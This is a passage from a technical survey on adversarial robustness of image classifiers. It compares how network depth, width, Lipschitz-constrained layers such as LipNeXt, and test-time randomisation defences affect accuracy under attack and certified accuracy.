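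The last column, calculated from the reported figures, gives roughly the share of correctly labelled images that keep their correct label under attack, and it barely changes. If that share had stayed at 68.0%, the higher clean accuracy of ResNet-638 would alone have raised robust accuracy to 45.7%, which accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 points gained. Robust accuracy did improve, and accuracy on unaltered images rose with it. But the gain comes mostly from recognising objects better, so it is weak evidence that depth makes a correct label harder to overturn.

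Other training choices mattered as much as depth, or more. ResNet-152 had 20.9% robust accuracy when trained on attacked and unaltered images together, and 39.2% when trained on attacked images alone. Xie and Yuille attribute the difference to batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network using averages over a batch of images. Attacked and unaltered images have different averages, so mixing them spoils the rescaling. Using fixed averages for the last ten passes through the data raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%, a larger gain than came from increasing the depth to 338 layers. Changing the batch size moved ResNet-152's accuracy between 41.9% and 43.3%, a range nearly as wide as the gain from adding 48 layers.

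### Where the extra layers go

Where layers are added can matter more than how many are added. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, started from WideResNet-34-10, a residual network with 34 layers and ten times as many filters as the basic design. It has three stages, each with five blocks of two layers, and four layers outside the stages. Each new stage halves the image resolution and doubles the number of filters.

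One study varied the number of blocks in each of a network's three stages, using one, three, five, seven or nine, and trained all 125 layouts on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Under 20-step PGD, robust accuracy differed by about 6 points across layouts with about 20 million parameters. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters did worse than some with 20 million. The best layout had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. The standard layout of five blocks per stage ranked 45th.

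Huang and colleagues then changed one stage at a time and kept five blocks in each of the others. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy. Removing some blocks from the last stage raised it, but deleting the entire stage left the network about 2 points worse than the standard design.

The winning layout has 38 layers in 17 blocks, four layers more than the standard network, so this result is not a case for shallower networks. It has only about half as many parameters, however. Because the number of filters doubles twice, adding a block to the last stage adds about 16 times as many weights as adding one to the first.

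Changing the width of the last stage partly separates the two effects. Huang and colleagues kept all 34 layers and reduced that stage's width factor from 10 to 4. This gave 55.0% robust accuracy with 17 million parameters, about as good as the best result from changing depth. The harm therefore seems to come from too many weights in the last stage, whether depth or width adds them.

They also measured sensitivity directly, using PGD to search for the largest ratio between the change in the scores and the change in the input for each test image, then averaging these ratios. The average rose from block to block within a stage but dropped between stages. Narrowing the first stage made the early blocks less sensitive but not the network as a whole, so the product bound would have been a poor predictor of these trained networks' overall sensitivity.

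The effect of layout shrinks under a stronger attack. Huang and colleagues compared an enlarged network with a narrow last stage against a standard network of about the same size, both with ordinary adversarial training. The network with the narrow last stage scored 2.3 points higher under 20-step PGD and 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack. They report only PGD scores for the 125 layouts, so the 6-point spread may also be smaller under AutoAttack.

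### Scaling studies and the current record

More recent work has concentrated on size, data and computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight WideResNets with 28 to 82 layers and 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets held between 5 and 100 million synthetic images, which generative models had produced in imitation of CIFAR-10. For images of a given quality, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss with

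$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better synthetic images lower $B$ and $E$.

Depth enters this formula only through $N$, so the formula predicts the same loss for a shallow, wide network and a deep, narrow one with the same number of parameters. No two of the eight networks are the same size, so comparing them doesn't directly test this prediction.

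The formula did help to find better ways of using computation. It implies that, with good synthetic images, parameters and training images should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues accordingly trained WideResNet-82-8, with 79 million parameters, and got 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best WideResNet-70-16 got 70.69% with 267 million parameters and the same training computation. The new network was also half as wide and was trained on more images, so its extra 12 layers may not have contributed to the gain.

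Their best network, WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record for robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% without adding depth, and with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It took networks that had finished adversarial training and inserted a simple operation before each nonlinear function. The operation replaces a value with its average over the training set if the two are close, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This removes many small changes, including some of the attacker's.

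This network led Bunzel's comparison, although *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the unmodified WideResNet-94-16 first on RobustBench. Either way, the top network has the same underlying architecture. The extra 1.57 points warrant some caution because the inserted operation has zero slope near the average, which blocks the gradients that most attacks follow. AutoAttack's gradient-free search partly checks for this problem, but an attack tailored to the operation would be a better test.

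The remaining gap in robust accuracy is smaller than it looks. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team reviewed the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network, and judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the original label unclear or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. The team estimates that people would label about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, assuming that they get right every image the network got right.

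Their formula also levels off near 90%. It implies that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the best network used somewhat more than 10²¹. An extrapolation over nearly nine orders of magnitude is fragile, especially because all the networks it is based on are WideResNets.

### Transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let every patch use information from every other patch. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 95.76% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy is 0.31 points below the record, while the clean accuracy is about 2 points above that of the record network.

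Most of the improvement came from longer training:

| Network | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

In the standard designs, ViT-B has 12 layers and ViT-L has 24. With equal training, ViT-L scored only 0.86 points higher, and that gain can't be attributed to depth alone because ViT-L is also a third wider. Training ViT-L five times as long added 2.80 points.

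*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports no correlation between the number of parameters and robustness among the image models it compares, though vision transformers were generally more robust than convolutional networks. The paper measures robustness by how much a model relies on robust features of the image, not by its accuracy under a worst-case attack.

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) tested GPT-2-style transformers with different numbers of layers and a fixed embedding size of 256. In context hijacking, misleading material placed before a question changes the model's answer. Accuracy fell as this material grew longer, but it fell less in networks with more layers. The deeper networks also had more parameters, so depth may not be the only reason for the difference. A longer context is also a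 very different threat from a small change to every pixel.

### What a clean test of depth would need

A weak attack can make a deep network look robust when it is not. Xie and Yuille trained one ResNet-152 on a mixture of attacked and unaltered images, using only five attack steps in training. Its accuracy was 41.5% under 10-step PGD, 17.6% under 20 steps, 0.2% under 100 and zero under 2,000. A weak attack can also make the less robust of two networks look better. With 30 attack steps in training, a network trained on the mixture scored 56.2% under 10-step PGD, while one trained on attacked images alone scored 52.5%. Under 2,000 steps, the network trained on the mixture scored 20.9% and the other scored 39.2%.

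These networks all have the same depth, but depth gives an attack more opportunities to fail, because the gradient can shrink or become erratic as it travels back through the layers. Xie and Yuille's comparison of depths looks sound in this respect. Going from 500 to 2,000 attack steps lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points for both ResNet-152 and ResNet-638, so stopping the attack too soon does not explain the deeper network's lead.

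Parameters and computation are harder to separate from depth. Adding blocks at constant width increases both, so keeping them constant requires narrower layers. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters. A WideResNet-100-5, with four times as many blocks and half the width, would have about 38 million and need roughly the same computation per image. A test of depth would therefore need two comparisons, one at constant width and one at constant size. If the deeper network did better in both, neither its extra parameters nor its width could explain the result. If it did better only at constant width, the extra parameters would be a more likely cause than depth.

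Both comparisons should use the same training images, the same budget and the same proportion of blocks in each stage. Depth also affects how easily a network trains, so each network needs its own search for a good learning rate and initialisation, with equal effort at every depth. The rule for when to stop training matters too. One standard network in Huang and colleagues' study had 53.1% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at its best point in training and 49.9% at the end, a larger difference than many of the reported effects of depth. Several training runs at each depth would show how much of the remaining difference between depths is due to chance.

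At every depth, the attack should run until further steps no longer lower robust accuracy, and it should include a search that does not use gradients. Experiments should report clean accuracy with every robust score, so that readers can tell whether the extra layers made predicted labels harder for an attack to change or only made more of them correct before the attack.

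## Deep networks built to have bounded sensitivity

If every layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product bound is at most 1 at any depth. Researchers call such a network 1-Lipschitz.

### From a margin to a certificate

Suppose a network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ and gives an image $x$ the label $c$ with margin $m$. An attacker adds a change $\delta$, and the scores move by $\Delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$, where $\|\Delta\|_2\le K\|\delta\|_2$. The label changes only if the score of some other label $j$ catches up with that of $c$. The gap between the two scores changes by $\Delta_c-\Delta_j$, which can be at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$ in size. The attacker does best by lowering one score and raising the other by the same amount. Therefore

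$$f_c(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta)\;\ge\; m-\sqrt2\,K\|\delta\|_2,$$

and the label cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

With a margin of 0.5 and $K=1$, the certified radius is about 0.35. Most papers on these networks test at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which requires a margin of only 0.2.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, but moving the image by about 0.07 was enough to reduce the margin to zero. By the formula above, that network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

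Once $K$ is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the network, whereas methods that add noise need many thousands. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) checked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute.

### Keeping each layer within the limit

The simplest method is spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. The layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, but it preserves length only in the direction it stretches most. For example, a matrix that multiplies one number by 2 and another by 0.2 would, after normalisation, multiply them by 1 and 0.1. Ten such layers would shrink the second number by a factor of ten billion.

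Orthogonal layers avoid this. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. All its singular values are 1, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. One method adds a penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|$ to the training loss, but this makes $W$ only approximately orthogonal, so the layer's Lipschitz constant may exceed 1.

Other methods compute an orthogonal matrix from freely adjustable weights. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

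$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where training may change $V$ in any way that keeps its columns independent. If $V$ has one column, $W$ reverses the component of the input along that column and leaves the rest alone, like a mirror. With more columns it reverses more directions. A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, so the network relies on a stack of them. For convolutions, the layer takes a Fourier transform of the image, applies one such matrix at each frequency and transforms the result back. BRONet, the network Lai and colleagues built from these layers, was the strongest of its kind in 2025.

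Residual blocks need a different treatment because the usual estimate of the constant of a block $x+g(x)$, which is 1 plus the constant of $g$, can be far too high. If $g(x)=-0.5x$, the estimate is 1.5, but the block halves its input, so its true constant is 0.5. Hu and colleagues therefore made $g$ linear in their LiResNet, so that each block computes $x+\mathrm{Conv}(x)$. This equals a single convolution with 1 added to the central weight that links each channel to itself, and its constant can be estimated directly. The nonlinear functions sit between the blocks. The training loss penalises the product of the constants rather than fixing each one at 1, and the certificate divides by that product.

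The convex potential layer, one of the designs that Brau and colleagues describe, keeps the nonlinear function inside the block and subtracts the correction:

$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

If $x$ is a single number, the slope of this function is 1 where ReLU outputs zero and −1 elsewhere. In higher dimensions, the block also never moves two inputs farther apart.

Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, can also bound the sensitivity of the whole network at once, which gives a tighter limit than multiplying the layers' constants. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) builds this method into training. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of neurons. The paper also splits the problem by layer to save memory, but the best value for each layer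 is then the square of its largest singular value, so the limit is again the product of the layers' constants.

### Why shrinking layers are hard to stack

A layer that shrinks some directions loses information about the image and weakens the gradient that training sends back through the same weights. In a very deep network, the early layers may receive almost no gradient. Orthogonal matrices prevent this in the weighted sums, but the nonlinear functions can still cause it. For example, ReLU turns (2, −5) into (2, 0), and the gradient for the second number becomes zero.

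Many 1-Lipschitz networks use the MaxMin activation, which takes numbers in pairs and puts the larger one first. It turns (2, 5) into (5, 2) and leaves (5, 2) as it is. Reordering the numbers preserves the Euclidean norm of both the vector and the gradient. Different inputs can still produce the same output, so the network can bring images of one class together. Luo and colleagues trace the idea to 2019 work by Anil and colleagues, which showed that a Lipschitz-constrained network must preserve the gradient's norm at each layer to remain expressive.

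Hu and colleagues tested how well three designs perform as networks get deeper, using the same loss, width and type of activation. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255.

| Blocks | Plain convolutions (%) | Ordinary residual blocks (%) | LiResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1 | 66.6 |

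A single convolution can compute anything a linear residual block can, so the seven-point lead over plain convolutions at 12 blocks must come from easier training. LiResNet also soon stopped improving with depth. It reached 66.9% at 30 blocks and stayed there at 36. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet with 200 classes, certified accuracy peaked at 24 blocks and then fell slightly.

### Training for larger margins

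An ordinary network can raise its margins by multiplying all its scores by a constant, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so a larger margin on one image can limit the margin on another. If two images with different labels lie a distance $d$ apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than $d$.

The loss used for LiResNet raises each wrong label's score by the most that an attacker could gain within a certain radius, and trains the network to still rank the correct label first. The radius starts at zero for an image the network misclassifies and grows towards the target as the network becomes more robust on that image. Lai and colleagues added a loss that gives less weight to images whose margins are already large, which leaves more capacity for the others.

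These choices matter about as much as the layers do. On ImageNet, BRONet's certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255 was 37.6%, compared with 35.3% for LiResNet. When Lai and colleagues made the changes one at a time, the new loss added 1.3 points, and a length-preserving pooling step and the orthogonal layers added 0.5 points each.

### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, presented in January 2026, was designed to make 1-Lipschitz networks much larger. It represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. One block does the following:

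1. Add a learned number at each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix $R$.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, and equal shares down, left and right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by $R^\top$, which reverses the effect of $R$ on the channels, then by a second orthogonal matrix $M$, and add a bias.
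5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

In symbols, with $X$ for the input, $p$ for the learned position numbers, $S$ for the shift, $b$ for the bias and $\sigma$ for the last step,

$$Z=\sigma\big(MR^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big).$$

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. Adding fixed numbers moves all inputs equally, the orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, the shift only rearranges values, and taking absolute values can only preserve or reduce the distance. In exact arithmetic, the block's constant is therefore known to be at most 1 without needing to be estimated. After the last block, the network reduces each channel to its ℓ2 length over all positions, which cannot increase distances either.

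The shifts replace the convolutions in LiResNet and BRONet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify this with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap round at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves every distance only if its filter has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. The theorem also needs the filter to be small compared with the image, a condition missing from its statement. For example, on a ring of three values, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve every distance. The usual 3 × 3 filters on larger grids meet the condition.

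Without the shifts, LipNeXt cannot combine information from different positions before the final pooling, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels also lowered it, to 67.4%.

LipNeXt also changes how training keeps the matrices orthogonal. LiResNet has to estimate the constant of each block repeatedly, and BRONet has to rebuild its orthogonal matrices and work with complex numbers. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies each one by a small rotation at every training step. The rotation is the matrix exponential

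$$\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\cdots,\qquad A^\top=-A.$$

Computing this exactly is slow, but large models train with small steps, for which the first few terms are enough. For a two-dimensional rotation of 0.01 radians, stopping after the squared term changes lengths by about one part in 800 million. These errors build up, so after each pass through the data the trainer replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Leaving out this correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points.

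This makes training a network of a given size much faster. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

The table compares the networks at a radius of 36/255. Some used extra training images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
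|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet, later training recipe | 83 million | No | 81.0 | 69.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
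| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 0.6 points higher than that of a BRONet of about the same size, so most of its advantage comes from being easier to enlarge. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt leads the best BRONet by 0.5 points, with about 23 times as many parameters. The ImageNet comparison somewhat favours BRONet, which gained 3.1 points from generated images that LipNeXt did not use.

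LipNeXt's lead is larger on ImageNet at a radius of 1, where its two-billion-parameter model had 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy. LiResNet had 14.2% certified accuracy and 18.8% clean accuracy, but it had only about one-fortieth as many parameters.

### Does depth help LipNeXt?

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson ran three scaling tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. They varied the width with the depth fixed at 32 layers, the depth with the width fixed at 2,048, and both together with the model size held at about one billion parameters. Each cell below gives the setting and the certified accuracy.

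| Width, at 32 layers | Depth, at width 2,048 | Depth × width, at one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024: 22.9% | 8: 22.4% | 8 × 8,192: 28.6% |
| 1,456: 24.5% | 16: 24.7% | 16 × 5,792: 29.2% |
| 2,048: 26.2% | 32: 26.2% | 32 × 4,096: 30.0% |
| 2,896: 28.2% | 64: 26.9% | 64 × 2,896: 29.6% |
| 4,096: 30.0% | 128: 26.8% | 128 × 2,048: 28.9% |

Together, the second and third columns separate the effect of depth from that of size. Going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy both at constant width and at constant size, so the extra parameters cannot be the whole explanation. Depth is useful here because each block moves information by only one position, so a deeper network can relate parts of the image that are further apart. Beyond 32 layers, certified accuracy rose slightly and then levelled off at constant width, but fell at constant size.

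Adding parameters through width improved certified accuracy more than adding them through depth. Starting from 32 layers of width 2,048, doubling the width raised certified accuracy by 3.8 points and quadrupling the depth raised it by 0.6, though both bring the network to about a billion parameters.

The table's finding that 32 layers is best may be due to chance or differences in training. A network with 128 layers of width 2,048 appears in two of the tests, with results of 26.8% and 28.9%. This 2.1-point difference is larger than the 1.4 points between the best and worst shapes at one billion parameters. The tests do show that a 128-layer network can train successfully under the constraint, which plain convolutions in the LiResNet experiments failed to do at 18 blocks.

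### The cost in accuracy

Hu and colleagues report that ordinary networks reach clean accuracies in the high 90s on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt now reaches 92.7%, within a few points of ordinary networks and within one point of the adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16. The gap is wider on ImageNet, where LipNeXt reaches 57.0%. Xie and Yuille's adversarially trained ResNet-152 reaches 62.1%, even though it was trained against a much larger perturbation budget.

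The number of classes seems to be part of the problem. Hu and colleagues found that going from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained LiResNet by about 10 points. When they trained the network for certificates at a radius of 1, the same change lowered both clean and certified accuracy by about 30 points. They suggest that keeping a safe distance between all the classes gets harder as their number grows.

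Brau and colleagues prove that networks with sorting activations such as MaxMin, and 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU, can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. These theorems address the objection that a Lipschitz constant of 1 prevents a network from representing a good classifier, but they cover only functions with one output and don't show that training will find the right weights. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that the classes in many standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on every image. The low accuracies therefore seem to reflect limits of current designs, training and data more than a mathematical barrier.

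More training data improves certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points. But each doubling requires twice as many new examples as the last, and Brau and colleagues doubt that the doubling can continue indefinitely.

### Small radii and a single norm

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 steps on the 0–255 scale, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each. An attack that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every value is twelve times as large in ℓ2, so these certificates do not cover it. Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the ℓ2 radius grows, from 81.7% at 36/255 to 55.8% at 108/255 for the best LipNeXt model. Even the larger radius, about 0.42, is below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

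Luo and colleagues prove a version of the certificate formula for every ℓp norm, in which the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2 for ℓ∞. The difficult part is building the layers, because an orthogonal matrix preserves ℓ2 length but can magnify an ℓ∞ change by up to the square root of the width. Brau and colleagues also point to text classifiers whose certificates are measured by the number of characters an attacker may insert, delete or replace.

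Attention, the operation that lets each part of a transformer's input use information from every other part, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Researchers have built substitutes with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In the LiResNet experiments, a network using one of these substitutes had 56.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, about ten percentage points below LiResNet.

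### When the computed constant is too low

A certified radius is valid only if the Lipschitz constant used to calculate it is at least as large as the true one. Power iteration, the standard way to estimate a largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and colleagues of the reference program for the method on which LiResNet is based. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded. Methods that approach the singular value from above avoid this error.

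LipNeXt does not estimate its Lipschitz constant, but it is trained with 16-bit numbers, so its matrices are orthogonal only up to rounding. Brau and colleagues warn that the guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. If each block increased distances by 0.4%, the product bound for 32 blocks would be 1.14, and a certified radius of 0.35 would shrink to 0.31. With 128 blocks, the bound would be 1.67 and the radius would shrink to 0.21.

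## Ways to randomise a network at the moment of use

The 1-Lipschitz networks described above always give the same image the same label, so an attacker can test a change in advance and know whether it will work. A randomised classifier removes that certainty by making a new random draw for each prediction.

The attacker does best by choosing the one change that fools as many configurations as possible. Suppose a defence picks one of ten equally likely configurations. If the most damaging change fools three of them, the attack succeeds 30% of the time, and if it fools nine, 90% of the time. The defence's strength therefore depends on how little the configurations' weaknesses overlap, and adding more configurations with the same weakness does not make it safer.

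In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe that changing an input in a random direction rarely fools a network, and that networks with the same design but different starting weights have different weak spots. They conclude that a randomised network is strictly harder to attack than a fixed one. This conclusion is too strong, because an attacker can do damage without fooling every configuration, and fooling them all is no harder than fooling one if they share a weak spot.

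A gradient attack can look for shared weak spots by averaging. At each step, the attacker draws $k$ configurations $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and follows

$$g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta_i,x,y).$$

Averaging the gradient over $k$ randomly drawn configurations, known as expectation over transformation, shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt k$ and keeps the part that the configurations share. It takes $k$ times the computation. Many early tests of randomised defences used few draws, and later attacks broke several of those defences. The accuracies below therefore apply only to the attacks that the proposers ran.

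### The input

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, left the network as it was and randomised the image. One prediction takes three steps:

1. Resize the 299 × 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels on a side.
2. Place it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fill the rest with zeros.
3. Run the network once on the result.

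The range of sizes determines the amount of randomness, and this range allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The method needs no retraining. Xie and colleagues report almost no extra running time, although the frame holds 23% more pixels than the original image. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks labelled correctly without resizing and padding, the method reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the network.

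Their attacks included the one-step gradient attack with a budget of 10/255 and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The table shows accuracy under attack for an ordinarily trained Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2.

| Patterns the attacker used | Inception-v3, C&W (%) | Inception-v3, one step (%) | Adversarially trained, C&W (%) | Adversarially trained, one step (%) |
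|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 52.4 | 98.8 | 94.3 |
| 1 | 97.4 | 51.8 | 99.1 | 95.2 |
| 21 | 62.9 | 32.8 | 86.1 | 87.9 |

Xie and colleagues argued that attacking all 12,528 patterns at once would take too much computation. But attacking 21 patterns was enough to cut Inception-v3's accuracy under C&W by about a third. Under the one-step attack, accuracy was 30.4% on the 21 patterns the attack was built for and only slightly higher, 32.8%, on freshly drawn ones, so the patterns have much more in common than one would expect from so many.

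The C&W scores in the first two rows also overstate the defence's strength. C&W seeks the smallest change that will alter the label, so it leaves the image just across the boundary between two labels, where almost any disturbance can push it back. In a separate test, enlarging the attacked images from 330 to 331 pixels on a side gave Inception-v3 97.8% accuracy. An attacker allowed a fixed amount of change would have no reason to stop so close to the boundary.

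Xie and colleagues combined the method with the adversarially trained network and entered it in a defence contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. They averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns per image, which multiplies the computation by 30. The contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), lists the entry in second place, with a score of 0.924 over 156 attacks. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. All the defences faced the same attacked images, so none of the attacks targeted the resizing in particular.

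### Activations

An activation is the number that one unit in a layer outputs. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, start from game theory. They treat attacker and defender as opponents in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games the best strategy is generally a random one, as in rock-paper-scissors. The theory does not say which random strategy is best, and theirs is to remove activations at random. In each layer, a prediction does the following:

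1. Compute the activations $h_1,\dots,h_a$ as usual.
2. Give each one a probability $p_j=|h_j|/\sum_k|h_k|$.
3. Draw $r$ times from these probabilities, with replacement.
4. Set every activation that never came up to zero, and divide each of the others by $1-(1-p_j)^r$, its chance of coming up at least once.

Suppose a layer outputs 6, 3 and 1, and the number of draws $r$ is 3. The activations survive with probabilities of 94%, 66% and 27%. If the 1 survives, it is scaled up to 3.7, so its average over many predictions is still 1. A smaller $r$ makes the network more random and less accurate. With as many draws as activations and no retraining, the clean accuracy of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.8% to 83.3%.

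Under a multi-step attack with a budget of 4/255, the original network had 31.0% accuracy and the pruned one had 76.7%. The attacker averaged ten draws per step. But when Dhillon and colleagues attacked the original network and gave the resulting images to the pruned one, its accuracy was only 50.8%. This second attack ignored the randomness and still lowered accuracy far more, so the averaged attack was not finding the worst changes. They explain that attacks on the pruned network are noisier and need more computation. One gradient for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs, and averaging 1,000 draws would have taken about six hours.

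Dropout, normally a training method, is simpler because every unit has the same chance of removal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, kept it on after training. For each prediction, the network switches off each unit in a single layer near the output with probability $r'$ and divides the remaining activations by $1-r'$. They choose $r'$ by raising it until clean accuracy has dropped as far as they will accept. Each prediction still takes one pass through the network.

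On CIFAR-10, a test-time dropout rate of 0.7 reduced the C&W attack's success rate from 100% to 43.3%. Clean accuracy was 77%, compared with about 80% for the same trained network without test-time dropout. With activation pruning on the same design, the attack succeeded 77.8% of the time at similar clean accuracy. These attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, which makes them easier to resist.

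Dhillon and colleagues had found that dropout gave little protection. The 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues, which has the same two lead authors as the dropout paper, reported nearly the same result. Across several attack strengths, PGD failed on average 29.2% of the time against the undefended network, 29.4% against activation pruning and 32.6% against dropout at a rate of 0.7. Evidently, testing with a single attack can reverse the ranking of two defences.

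A third way to randomise activations is to add noise to them. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) add Gaussian noise before every convolution. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they used a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before the others. To make a prediction, they run the network several times with fresh noise each time, add up the probabilities it gives each label and choose the label with the highest total. Their experiments used 50 runs, although about ten gave nearly the same clean accuracy.

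The network must also be trained with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise only at test time, clean accuracy fell to about 20%. When they added it during both training and testing, a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 had 86.1% accuracy under a C&W attack, compared with 8.9% for an undefended network. Under a stronger setting of the same attack, the figures were 34.8% and 2.2%. Adversarial training with PGD gave slightly more robustness but took about ten times as long.

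Averaging 50 runs improved accuracy by about eight points under weaker attacks but reduced it under the strongest ones. If an attack fools 60% of runs, a single run is right 40% of the time, but the combined answer of many runs is nearly always wrong. Averaging makes the network's answer more predictable for both the user and the attacker. Randomised smoothing uses this predictability to certify robustness.

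### Weights

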